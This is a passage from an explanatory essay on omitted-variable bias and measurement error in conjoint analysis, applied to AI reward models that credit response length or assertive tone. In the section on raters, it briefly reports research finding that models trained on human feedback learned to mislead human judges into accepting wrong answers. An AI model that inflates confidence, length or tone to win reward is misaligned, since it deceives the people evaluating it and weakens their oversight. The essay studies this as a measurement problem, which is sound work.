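where *e* is the part of accuracy that has nothing to do with length. An analyst who could observe *U* directly and ran a linear regression would give length a weight of 0.6, although nobody cares about it. In general, if the included attribute has a true weight of β₁, the missing one has β₂, and their correlation is ρ, the regression gives the included one

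$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \rho\,\beta_2$$

for standardised variables. Economists call the second term omitted-variable bias. The sample size doesn't appear in it, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the analyst more confident of the wrong number.

The 0.6 also reflects the correlation in this dataset, not just people's preferences. If the correlation were 0.2, the same people would appear to give length a weight of 0.2. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about finished reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They use a linear fit to measure how much a reward relies on a feature, and note that the result depends on the responses included in the fit as well as on the reward.

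The missing attribute may belong to the person instead of the response. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) imagine a chatbot whose users judge the answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. A model that ignores expertise will overestimate how much the general public likes jargon. Expertise is the same for both responses in a pair, so on its own it would cancel out of the comparison. It matters here because it changes the weight on jargon.

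### Shrinkage

Leaving an attribute out of a logit model shrinks the estimated weights on the other attributes toward zero, even if the missing attribute is uncorrelated with them. The omission adds noise, but the model fixes the variance of its random part at π²/3 (about 3.29), so the extra noise results in smaller weights. In a linear regression, the same omission would only add noise.

Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, derives the size of the fall. If the missing attribute has weight β₂, every remaining weight is multiplied by

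$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_2)/3.29}}$$

Suppose that clarity has a weight of 1.0 and a missing, unrelated attribute has a weight of 2.0, both standardised. Then λ = 1/√(1 + 4/3.29) = 0.67, so the estimated weight of clarity is about two thirds of its true weight. If the weights were 0.1 and 0.2, λ would be 0.99, because the missing attribute would add almost nothing to the existing noise.

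The formula slightly underestimates how much the weights shrink, because adding another variable to the random part also changes the shape of its distribution. Cramer simulated samples of 3,000 choices for a case where the formula gives 0.70. The average estimate was 0.66 of the true weight when the missing variable had a normal distribution, and 0.61 when it took only two equally likely values. Other distributions gave results closer to the formula.

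For many purposes, this shrinkage does no harm. As with other kinds of noise, the ratios of the weights stay about the same. In Cramer's simulations, the average effect of an attribute on the probability of a choice didn't change either. The weights are smaller, but the predicted probabilities also move towards 50%, where a given change in utility affects the probability most. But the analyst can't compare the size of weights between models with different attribute lists. If clarity has a weight of 0.67 in one study and 1.0 in another that also measured accuracy, people may care about it equally in both.

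In the accuracy-and-length example, the two effects occur together. Length picks up 0.6 of accuracy's weight, and the part of accuracy that length doesn't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, joins the random part. The shrinkage factor is 1/√(1 + 0.64/3.29) = 0.915, so the estimated logit weight on length is about 0.6 × 0.915 = 0.55.

### A noisy measure of the right attribute

The natural remedy is to have someone score the responses for accuracy. With perfect scores, the model would recover the true weights of 1.0 and 0. Real scores contain errors, and their reliability is the share of their variation that reflects true differences. If the errors are random and the reliability is *r*, the weights before shrinkage are

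$$b_a = \frac{r(1-\rho^2)}{1-r\rho^2}, \qquad b_l = \frac{\rho(1-r)}{1-r\rho^2}$$

The table gives the weights after shrinkage, with the scores in the same units as true accuracy.

| Reliability of accuracy scores | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0 (same as no scores) | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Even when the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.7, which would satisfy many psychologists, length gets 40% as much weight as accuracy. A noisy score leaves some doubt about how accurate a response is, and the response's length is further evidence. The fitting procedure uses that evidence because it improves the predictions.

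Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, only reduced it to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the link that remained after controlling for the ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time.

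Larger samples make such false findings more common because they make any association easier to detect, including one that measurement error has produced. With 10,000 response pairs in the example, the standard error on the length weight would be about 0.025, so the false weight of 0.23 would be about nine standard errors from zero.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false findings were most common at moderate reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this came from assuming that both variables were equally unreliable. If the variable of interest has no measurement error, a worse measure of the confounder always leaves a larger false association. This case applies to length, which a computer can count exactly.

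Errors in accuracy scores may be systematic. Suppose the judge also gives longer responses too much credit, adding 0.3 to the accuracy score for each standard deviation of length. If the score's reliability was 0.7 before this bias, the fitted weight on length falls from 0.23 to about 0.06. Padding a response still raises its reward by 0.23 per standard deviation, because length now also raises the accuracy score, which has a weight of 0.58 and so adds 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.17. An analyst who looks only at the weight on length may conclude that the problem has almost gone away. A small weight on length is reassuring only if the other scores don't depend on length.

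### Why held-out data do not reveal the mistake

Modelers usually check their weights by predicting choices that they left out of the estimation. In the example, a model that uses only length picks the preferred response in about 60% of held-out pairs. A model with exact measurements of accuracy would reach only 67%, because the choices are noisy. Without accuracy scores, a model that gave length its correct weight of zero would do no better than chance, so the test ranks the wrong weight above the correct one.

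Adding imperfect accuracy scores doesn't change this. When the scores have a reliability of 0.7, the fitted model with its false length weight predicts about 65% of held-out choices, half a percentage point more than a model that uses the accuracy scores alone. A developer who picked the model that predicted more held-out choices would keep the reward for length.

Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The Sense and Non-sense of Holdout Sample Validation*, showed that this holds generally for linear regression when the held-out data resemble the estimation data. The biased weights include information about the missing variable, so they predict better than weights corrected for its absence. The paper's web appendix lists 26 marketing papers that combined such a correction with a holdout test, and several of them presented better predictions as support for the corrected model. The appendix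 also reports a simulation with yes-or-no choices. On similar held-out data, the uncorrected model had a mean squared error of 0.09 and the corrected one 0.11. On held-out data where the included variable was no longer correlated with the missing one, the corrected model did only slightly better, with an error of 0.17 against 0.18.

Reward modellers have reached the same conclusion. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder and warns that near-perfect performance on a held-out test can hide a wrong reward. Lamparth and colleagues go further and prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to a correlated feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

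The mistake becomes visible when the correlation between length and accuracy changes. Suppose newer models give short correct answers and long wrong ones, and the correlation becomes −0.6. The length-only model now picks the preferred response 40% of the time. The model with accuracy scores and a false length weight drops from 65% to about 62%, while the one that uses the scores alone stays at 64%. A new length-only model fitted to the new data would give length a weight of −0.55, and it would look as if people had come to dislike long answers. Reward models are particularly at risk of this reversal because training against a reward model changes the responses.

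### Styling, programming and price

Economists have dealt with the same problem in market data, where it most often distorts the weight on price. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, give car styling as an example. Buyers care about styling, but it is hard to put into numbers, so models of car choice typically leave it out. Manufacturers can charge more for an attractive car, so in sales data high prices go with good styling. Buyers then appear to mind high prices less than they do, a problem economists call price endogeneity.

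An error in the price weight affects every estimate of willingness to pay, because each estimate is an attribute's weight divided by the price weight. In one of Helveston and colleagues' simulations, a unit of the missing attribute was worth as much as a unit of price, and the two had a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, the estimated price weight is then half its true value, so people seem willing to pay twice as much as they would for every other attribute.

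In real data, a missing attribute can bias another attribute's weight enough to reverse its sign. Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, studied how 11,810 households in 172 markets chose between an antenna, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Cable companies with better programming could charge more, but the data contained no measure of programming quality. In the uncorrected model, the price weight was −0.02 for the poorest of five income groups and positive for the richest three, as if households in those three groups preferred to pay more. The number of cable channels had a negative weight.

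To correct this, Petrin and Train first predicted each cable price from the product's known attributes and the average price the same company charged in other markets. The residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted price, should be high where the company offers something good that the data don't record. They then added this residual to the choice model as an extra variable, called a control function. The price weight for the poorest group became −0.10, every income group now disliked high prices, and extra channels had a positive value. A different correction, which gives each product in each market its own constant, produced a price weight of −0.09.

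The method relies on prices in other markets as an instrument, a variable that affects the price but is otherwise unrelated to what households want. This assumption is plausible if a company's prices move together because of shared costs, but not if the cause is, say, a national advertising campaign that also makes people want cable. Petrin and Train left these prices out and found somewhat stronger price sensitivity, as one would expect if the instrument were slightly contaminated. The agreement between their two corrections is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both can rely on the same bad instrument.

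A reward model can make the same error about any attribute that people dislike but that usually accompanies quality. If the people in the example slightly disliked length, with a weight of −0.3, a model without accuracy scores would still give length a weight of about +0.27.

### Remedies for text

Measuring the missing attribute is the most practical remedy for text. As the table shows, score quality matters a great deal, and several independent judges are better than one. The analyst can also use the judges' agreement to estimate the reliability of the scores and correct the weights. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the weights. But if all the judges overrate long answers, their agreement will make the scores look more reliable than they are.

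Some developers skip the measurement and remove the statistical link between length and reward. This assumes that length should have no weight, which is true in the example but may not be in practice. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind but acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Forcing the correlation to zero also penalises accurate responses for being long, even when the length is necessary.

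The product constants that economists use are less helpful because they require many choices of the same product, while most responses in preference data appear only once or a few times. An analyst can instead give a constant to each language model that wrote responses. These constants absorb each model's general quality, but if a model's longer answers are also more accurate, the estimated weight on length will still include some of the effect of accuracy.

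Instruments are possible in principle. A developer could randomly tell the writing model to aim for 100 or 200 words, predict each response's length from that instruction, and add the residual to the choice model, as Petrin and Train did with prices. If the instruction changed only the length, the weight on length in the example would correctly fall to zero. But a model given twice the space will usually include more facts, so the instruction would also affect people's choices through those facts. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests using randomly assigned templates, which fix a response's format independently of its content, as an instrument that affects preferences only through the response's quality and not through surface features. Templates seem a poor fit, because format is itself a surface feature that readers may like or dislike. They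 would be more useful for measuring the weight on format.

A conjoint researcher avoids most of these problems by varying the attributes independently, although respondents may still guess at what they aren't told. Reward modellers can approximate this by rewriting responses. Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, did something similar with news photographs to find out whether outlets prefer smiling pictures of politicians they agree with. A simple smile detector would have ignored everything else in the picture, so they used a generative model to make versions of the same photograph with and without a smile, then compared how strongly a second model associated each version with a given outlet.

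It is harder to change just one thing in a text, because a longer version of an answer may also be more repetitive or sound more careful. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of assigning a text a label, such as "long", from the effect of changing that property as readers perceive it with everything else fixed. Only the second effect corresponds to a part-worth. The analyst also can't simply control for the rest of the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that a rich numerical representation of a text also contains the property under study, so controlling for the representation leaves no variation in that property to learn from, while a weak representation misses some of the confounders.

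Selecting existing pairs so that the longer response wins about half the time takes less work than rewriting, but is less effective. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores still depended on length after this balancing, apparently because the models learned mostly from a small set of easy examples in which length predicted the choice.

With rewritten pairs, developers can at least check whether the other attributes stayed the same. They can ask readers to rate both versions for accuracy and clarity, and discard the pairs whose ratings differ. Readers should choose between the versions before rating them. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that asking about a feature first draws people's attention to it and can change the preference being measured.

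## How people judge an option when an attribute is not shown

Respondents may believe that attributes go together even when the researcher varies them independently. Suppose the food-delivery survey shows only price and delivery time, combined at random. Respondents also care about the restaurant's rating, and they assume that a meal costing a dollar more comes from a restaurant rated 0.1 points higher. If a full rating point raises a meal's utility by 1.0 and an extra dollar by itself lowers it by 0.2, the net effect of the extra dollar is a drop of only 0.1. Faster delivery, with its part-worth of 1.0, then seems to be worth ten dollars instead of five.

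The error follows the same formula as omitted-variable bias, except that the respondents' belief replaces the correlation in the data, so rearranging the profiles cannot remove it. The ten-dollar figure correctly describes people who have only the price to judge a restaurant by, but it would mislead the designers of an app that displays ratings.

### What people do about a gap

*Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (Islam, Louviere and Burke, 2007) reviews several decades of experiments on missing information. Meyer (1981) found that people tended to assume a missing attribute was at the level they were used to, though they valued that level below neutral. Huber and McCann (1982) showed that people filled in a missing price or quality from the other, based on how they believed the two go together. Johnson and Levin (1985) found that people's evaluations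 fell as more information was missing, and Simmons and Lynch later suggested that people take the missing information itself as a bad sign. Many people ignore missing information, however, and seem to mark an option down only if they notice that something is missing.

These responses affect a conjoint study differently. If respondents assume the same average delivery time for every meal, it cancels out of any choice between meals. A penalty that they apply equally to every option also cancels out, although either response could affect whether they buy anything at all. Inferring the delivery time from another attribute is a bigger problem because it changes that attribute's weight.

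In most experiments on missing information, people knew that the attribute existed, often because they could see its level for a competing option. Respondents in a conjoint survey usually see no trace of an omitted attribute, except in surveys with partial profiles, which show a different subset of attributes in each question because there are too many for one screen. In 2004, the marketing researcher Eric Bradlow and two colleagues modelled how respondents fill these gaps from what they saw earlier. For example, someone who has seen several meals from one restaurant arrive in 20 minutes may assume 20 minutes when that restaurant appears again without a time. The researchers found that such learning can shift the relative importance of the attributes, and that giving people different information beforehand could change how they filled the gaps.

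Alba and Cooke (2004), in *When Absence Begets Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, welcomed the model but doubted that people always infer missing values, or infer them in the same way. They argued that whether and how people do so depends on how they understand the task, how much effort an inference takes, and their existing beliefs about how attributes are related. Bradlow, Hu and Ho, in *Modeling behavioral regularities of consumer learning in conjoint analysis*, then added several more rules people might use to fill gaps. These rules make the model more realistic, but an analyst with one dataset may find it hard to tell which rule people used.

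### Pizza and juice

Islam and colleagues ran the most systematic test of withholding attributes altogether. Their pizza descriptions always gave the brand and price, and could also give the crust, number of toppings, delivery time, whether delivery was free, and whether the pizza came with garlic bread, chicken wings or salad. Juice descriptions always gave the brand, price and type of fruit, and could also give the percentage of real juice, whether it was fresh or from concentrate, number of packs, added vitamin C, sugar, calcium, and packaging.

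Seven attributes that can each be present or absent give 128 combinations. The researchers used 32 of them as conditions, chosen so that each attribute appeared in half the conditions and each pair of attributes appeared together equally often. They assigned 18 marketing students to each condition. Every student read 32 descriptions, one at a time, and said whether they would buy each product. The researchers then fitted a model in which withholding an attribute could change both the average utility of a product and the scale.

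Hiding any of the seven pizza attributes made choices more consistent. Hiding the crust, toppings or delivery time raised the estimated scale by about 30% in each case, and hiding whether delivery was free raised it by about 10%. For juice, hiding the percentage of real juice had the largest effect, raising the scale by about 60%. Hiding vitamin C or calcium made no clear difference.

In the earlier finding, leaving out an attribute added noise because the people choosing could still see it and respond to it, and only the analyst lacked it. Here the students couldn't see it either, so their choices had one less source of variation. The greater consistency may also come partly from agreement between students, since those who disagree about thin crust can't show it when the crust isn't mentioned. The model can't separate such disagreement from one student's own inconsistency.

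Once the model allowed for the change in scale, withholding an attribute had no detectable effect on the average utility of a pizza. The estimated utility of a pizza with no stated delivery time fell between those for 20 and 30 minutes, equivalent to a delivery time of about 27 minutes. The students may have assumed a typical delivery time, or they may not have thought about it. Both explanations predict nearly the same result here, because the times in the survey ran from 10 to 40 minutes and a typical time was near the middle.

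Hiding an attribute did change average utility for juice. Students were more likely to buy when they didn't know the number of packs, the packaging, or whether the juice contained added sugar, and less likely when they didn't know the percentage of real juice. Islam and colleagues suggest that students compared the levels in the survey with what they knew from shops. Many juices contain little real fruit juice, so students may have assumed a low figure when the percentage was missing. The direction of the effect therefore depends partly on which levels the researcher picked. If every pizza with a stated time had arrived within 15 minutes, hiding the time would probably have appeared to lower utility. The effects were also small. For example, students said they would buy 52.1% of juices when the number of packs was missing and 49.4% when it was present.

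### Why a similar experiment found large effects

Louviere and Islam, in *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*, used the same design in a web survey, with 32 conditions for pizza and 32 for juice, and again 18 people in each. This time they estimated separate weights in each condition and divided them by the price weight to get willingness to pay, which removes differences in scale. The results were more worrying, because willingness to pay varied widely between conditions. For pizza, the price weight itself depended on whether people saw the number of toppings and the delivery time. For juice, most of the variation was associated with whether people saw the percentage of real juice, and showing the packaging changed the value of many other attributes.

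The two analyses mostly test different things. Islam and colleagues fitted one set of part-worths to all the conditions for a product, so they could test whether hiding the toppings made people less inclined to buy a pizza, but not whether it made them care less about its price. Louviere and Islam tested the trade-offs, which would change if people inferred quality from price. Both results can be true, because people could be just as willing to buy pizza overall while relying more on price or brand when they know less.

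But some of the variation in willingness to pay must be statistical noise. Each condition had only 576 yes-or-no answers, from which nearly twenty weights had to be estimated when all attributes were present. Dividing by an uncertain price weight makes the results even more erratic. With 32 conditions, roughly 70% of estimates would fall outside the 95% confidence bounds of the mean even if all the true values were identical, because the mean of 32 estimates is much more certain than any one of them. Louviere and Islam point out that many estimates lie far outside these bounds. Their regressions of willingness to pay on which attributes were present are better evidence that the true values differ, but they include so many tests that some effects would reach significance by chance.

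The two papers also contradict each other on noise. Islam and colleagues say that extra information makes choices noisier, which matches the experiments with long lists of filler attributes described earlier. Louviere and Islam say that choices were least noisy when people saw all the attributes, though they don't include the analysis. If they judged noise by how well each model fitted, their result may arise partly because a model with more attributes has more weights to adjust.

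A smaller experiment looked directly at the use of brand as a clue. In *The Impact of Varying Amounts of More and Less Salient Product Information*, Wise and Louviere had 194 people choose among four pizza brands. People who knew only brand and price would pay $1.18 more for Pizza Haven than for Pizza Hut. With eight more attributes, the premium was $0.78. The premiums for Domino's and Eagle Boys also fell, from $0.33 to $0.04 and from $0.94 to $0.33. This would make sense if people used the brand to guess at quality and stopped when they had better information. However, showing four attributes of little importance raised the Pizza Haven premium to $2.06. With about 50 people per condition and no significance tests, the pattern could be due to chance. Wise and Louviere attribute the changes to differences in scale, but that can't be right, because each premium is a ratio of two weights and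 scale cancels out.

Overall, it seems likely that withholding an important attribute changes trade-offs, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

### The smartphone surveys

The size of the change matters a great deal in court, where a survey may put a dollar value on one minor feature of a complicated product. Apple accused Samsung of infringing three touchscreen patents and hired John Hauser, a marketing professor at MIT, to measure what buyers would pay for the patented features. One was a "rubberband" effect that helps users see when they have reached the edge of a document. In Hauser's smartphone survey, people chose 16 times among four hypothetical Samsung phones described by price and six features, including the touchscreen. The results implied that buyers would pay $100 more for the patented features on a phone with a base price of $199.

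In the *Order Denying Apple's Renewed Motion for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014), Judge Lucy Koh admitted Hauser's survey as evidence but did not find it persuasive. Hauser had left out battery life, operating system, GPS and processor speed, which other surveys had found mattered a lot to buyers. The patented features made up $100 of the $422 that buyers would supposedly pay for the best version of all six features in his survey. Koh reasoned that their share would have been even smaller if Hauser had included the missing features.

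That point concerns the share, which would fall with a longer list even if $100 were right. Koh had other reasons to think the $100 itself was too high. Hauser's graphics drew attention to the patented features. They also showed a missing feature as a crossed-out name, which may have suggested that the phone had nothing in its place, although Samsung could have used a different design that did much the same job.

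Hauser (2012), in *Reply Declaration of John R. Hauser*, had already answered the complaint about omitted features. He argued that a survey covering every smartphone feature would be unreliable and that most conjoint surveys use eight attributes or fewer. He had told respondents to assume that all other features were the same on every phone, and one of Samsung's own experts had given the same instruction in a survey with only four features. Hauser also noted that Samsung's experts could have rerun his survey with changes to see whether the results differed, but had not done so.

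Hauser claimed that his instruction kept omitted features from affecting people's choices. It would if respondents followed it, but he gave no evidence that they did. Someone who sees a more expensive phone may find it hard not to imagine a faster processor.

In the consulting firm Analysis Group's *Conjoint Surveys Can Lead to Inflated Values of Minor Product Features*, the marketing professor David Reibstein goes further than the court did, saying that omitting major features can inflate the value of minor ones by up to 200%. One reason he gives is that people have to choose based on minor features when the major ones are all equal. This alone would not raise the dollar value of a minor feature, because price would gain influence too. His other reason is that a survey draws attention to features buyers would otherwise overlook, which could raise the weight of those features relative to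 price. The page doesn't identify the research behind the 200%. The firm also has an interest in the matter, because it supported one of Samsung's experts against Hauser, according to its *Apple v. Samsung Injunction Ruling (July 2014)* (2014).

Analysis Group's example is a later case about iPhones whose touchscreens could stop responding. An expert's survey put buyers' loss at $323 to $432 per phone, and the firm notes that the survey omitted camera, processor and brand. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Third Motion to Certify Class*, the court rejected that survey because it described the defect as certain to occur and as making the phone unusable, without saying that the touchscreen was at fault. The problem affected at most 5.6% of phones. The expert's second survey mixed up the failure rates of two models and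 left out Apple's free repairs during the first year. Because both surveys described the defect wrongly, the case is weak evidence of what happens when a survey leaves out other features.

Researchers could test the claim directly by randomly assigning respondents to surveys with or without battery life and processor speed, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the dollar value of the rubberband effect between the two groups.

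### Raters who cannot see accuracy

People who rate AI responses often have the same problem as a shopper who can see a product's price but not its quality. They can read a medical or legal answer, but they can't tell whether it is true unless they already know or take the time to check. Developers usually want raters to reward accuracy, so raters can't easily ignore it and have to judge it by cues such as confidence, detail and length. This can be sensible if, as in the earlier example, longer responses are more accurate. These cues mislead raters when they are poor guides to accuracy, or when a writer can produce them without being accurate.

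Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested one such cue, assertiveness, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively, had crowd workers mark errors in the responses, and compared the results with more careful expert annotations. The crowd workers trusted assertive responses too much and missed more of the factual errors in them. The models are now old, but the finding is still relevant because the weakness is in the human readers.

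Later experiments had similar results. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when they didn't make the answers more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers to reading and programming questions whose correct answers the researchers knew. Even with a few minutes to check, people accepted more wrong answers from models trained on human feedback than from the same models before that training.

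### An error in the judgement or in the model

A fitted reward model may give assertiveness a positive weight for at least three reasons. Raters may take an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy. They may judge accuracy well but also enjoy an assertive style. Or they may respond only to accuracy, and the weight on tone may reflect accuracy's effect. In the first two cases, the weight correctly describes what influenced the raters' choices, although a developer may not want to reward assertiveness.

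Held-out choices can't separate these explanations, but experiments on the raters can.

| Test | Raters infer accuracy from tone | Raters like the tone | The model misattributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tone more assertive and keep the facts the same | Choices move toward the assertive version | Choices move toward the assertive version | Choices stay the same |
| Ask raters how accurate each version is | They rate the assertive version higher | They rate both the same | They rate both the same |
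| Tell raters which claims are true | The effect of tone shrinks or disappears | The effect of tone remains | Tone has no effect either way |
| Add exact accuracy scores to the model | Tone keeps a positive weight | Tone keeps a positive weight | The weight on tone falls to zero |

The results would rarely be this clean, because raters can both like a tone and trust it too much. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is closest to the second row. Its result supports the inference explanation but doesn't rule out the other two in any particular dataset. Adding accuracy scores is the easiest test for a developer who already has preference data. But as the previous section showed, a weight that remains after the scores are added is weak evidence unless the scores are very good.

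Telling raters which claims are true is like showing pizza buyers the delivery time. A developer could have experts check a sample of responses, give the results to a random half of the raters, and compare how much weight the two halves put on tone. The informed half might put somewhat too much weight on accuracy, because a label reading "two false claims" draws more attention to accuracy than ordinary reading does. Koh had the same concern about Hauser's graphics.

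The remedies also differ, because better accuracy scores correct a model that credits the wrong attribute but do little about raters who trust the wrong cues. A developer could estimate the weight on tone and then set it to zero, as with length, but the weight on accuracy would still be too low. Suppose accuracy would have a weight of 1.0 if raters could see it, but their impressions of accuracy have a reliability of 0.4 and the raters discount those impressions accordingly. Their choices will then respond to true accuracy with a weight of about 0.4. Clarity, which they can judge from the page, keeps nearly its full weight, so a model fitted to these choices would give up too much accuracy for clarity, even with perfect scores for both. To learn how much accuracy matters to people, developers need choices from raters who know which answers are right.

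## Testing estimates against real choices

Even when a survey shows every attribute respondents care about, their choices have no real consequences for them. Nobody in the delivery survey pays for the meal or waits 40 minutes for it. Researchers therefore check conjoint estimates by using them to predict other choices, some much closer to real life than others.

| Test | What researchers try to predict | What success shows |
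|---|---|---|
| Holdout task | Choices from the same survey that they left out of the estimation | The model describes how people answer this survey |
| Later task that resembles a purchase | Choices from a mock shop shelf some weeks later | The estimates don't depend on the survey's format or on people's mood that day |
| Choice with real consequences | Choices that people have to pay for | The estimates still hold when a mistake costs something |
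| Market shares | How much of each product shops sell | Forecasts for whole products are right on average |
| Later behaviour | What each respondent goes on to do | The estimates hold for individuals in everyday life |

The tests become more realistic from top to bottom, but weaker in one respect. In a holdout task, a researcher can combine attribute levels freely, including in combinations that no shop sells. In everyday life, people usually choose among a few options that a company or clinic has put together, and a model can predict these choices even if some of its weights are wrong.

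The first two tests have a different weakness. If respondents pay little attention to price because they aren't spending anything, they will do the same in a holdout task or at a mock shelf, so a model that gives price too little weight will still predict their choices well.

### Choices that cost money

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether real consequences change people's answers in a conjoint study at a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Diners chose among dinner specials that differed in dishes and price. Some diners made only hypothetical choices, while for others the researchers drew one choice at random at the end, and the diner received that meal at its listed price. Because any choice could be drawn, these diners had a reason to answer every question truthfully.

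The researchers then used each group's estimates to predict which special each diner would pick from a new menu. The binding survey predicted the top choice correctly for 48% of diners, and the hypothetical survey for 26%. Binding choices also gave better predictions in a second experiment, with snacks.

This is strong evidence that hypothetical questions make predictions worse, but it doesn't show which weights were wrong. Diners who weren't paying may have cared too little about price, or they may have answered carelessly, which would shrink all the weights. The binding survey may also have predicted better partly because it was similar to the final choice.

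A larger body of research measures hypothetical bias in money. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay for a product with what they paid when the money was real. Many of the real-money studies used an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Others used a lottery in which each person names a maximum price, the researcher draws a price at random, and the person must buy at that price if it is no higher than their maximum. In both cases, people do best by naming the most they would really pay.

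On average, the hypothetical figures were 21% too high. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods such as conjoint analysis did worse than asking people outright. Many marketing researchers had expected conjoint to do better, because choosing among products is more like shopping and draws less attention to price. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's model, the overstatement for an everyday product is 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect methods. For specialty goods, which buyers put a lot of effort into choosing, the figures are 28% and 40%. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may answer the first few conjoint questions more or less at random and then stay consistent with those answers, or that they may compare the prices on the screen with one another and ignore how high they are.

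The difference between methods is less certain than the overall bias, because only 30 of the 115 comparisons used an indirect method. The real-money figures also depend on how researchers obtain them. When participants had practised in mock auctions first, the estimated overstatement by indirect methods rose from 19% to 46%.

These percentages mostly concern what people will pay for a whole product, which researchers usually calculate in a conjoint study as the highest price at which respondents would still choose the product over "none of these". Respondents who are too ready to buy will therefore seem willing to pay too much, even if they trade one attribute against another as they would in a shop. In the delivery survey, such eagerness would leave the value of faster delivery at five dollars. But if respondents minded price too little, the price weight might be 0.165 per dollar instead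 of 0.2, and faster delivery would seem to be worth about six dollars. Either problem could produce an average bias of 21%.

### Market shares

Few companies publish comparisons of conjoint forecasts with sales. Orme and Heft (1999) report one of the more successful ones in *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC* (choice-based conjoint). Orme worked for Sawtooth Software, which sells CBC software. They surveyed 600 shoppers in five grocery stores and asked each shopper to make 15 choices among familiar brands at different prices. They compared the predicted shares with sales at the same stores. The best model was off by 2.9 percentage points on average and the simplest by 4.7, and the correlations between predicted and actual shares ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

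Orme and Heft tested conjoint analysis under favorable conditions. They left out the weeks just after a price change, which made up 29% of the data, because a conjoint survey doesn't measure how much people stock up during a sale. In one category, sales rose as much as sixfold during short promotions. For another category, Orme and Heft modelled premium and discount brands separately because the stores gave them very different amounts of shelf space. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because some brands sold far more than others. A model that had only the brands' popularity right could achieve a high correlation even with a poor price weight.

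Other comparisons were less successful. In *Improving predictive validity of choice based conjoint models*, Natter and Feurstein (2000) found that their model did not accurately predict the market shares of eight brands until they corrected it with sales data. *Reality Check* reports that weights from choice experiments often differ markedly from those researchers infer from the market. Schipper's master's thesis, *Identifying Variables Impacting External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found smaller gaps between predicted and actual shares for products people buy often and for surveys with more respondents, and larger gaps in markets with more products.

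A model that does well on holdout tasks won't necessarily predict market shares well. Models that let tastes differ between people usually predict holdout choices better than a single set of average weights does. *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models* (2002) tested both kinds on four commercial pricing studies, covering 43 products and about two years of weekly sales. The more complex models predicted real market shares only about as well as the simple one.

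Orme and Heft, by contrast, found that allowing for different tastes improved their predictions. The results may differ because Orme and Heft interviewed shoppers in the stores whose sales they were predicting. Individual tastes are less useful for predicting a whole market if the sample doesn't represent its buyers well.

### What the same people did later

Health researchers have gone furthest in checking predictions for individuals. For the Dutch study *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) surveyed parents of newborns about hepatitis B vaccination. Parents chose between pairs of scenarios that differed in, among other things, what they knew about side effects and whether their friends were vaccinating. They also said how sure they were that they would vaccinate in the scenario they chose. Some weeks later, the researchers offered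 the vaccine to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study, then checked a national database to see whether the babies had received it.

| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted yes | 191 | 33 |
| Model predicted no | 17 | 6 |

Sensitivity is the share of people who said yes in real life for whom the model had predicted yes, here 191 of 208, or 92%. Specificity is the share of people who said no for whom the model had predicted no, here 6 of 39, or 15%. Overall, the model's predictions were correct for 80% of parents, but predicting yes for everybody would have been correct for 84%, the share who vaccinated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

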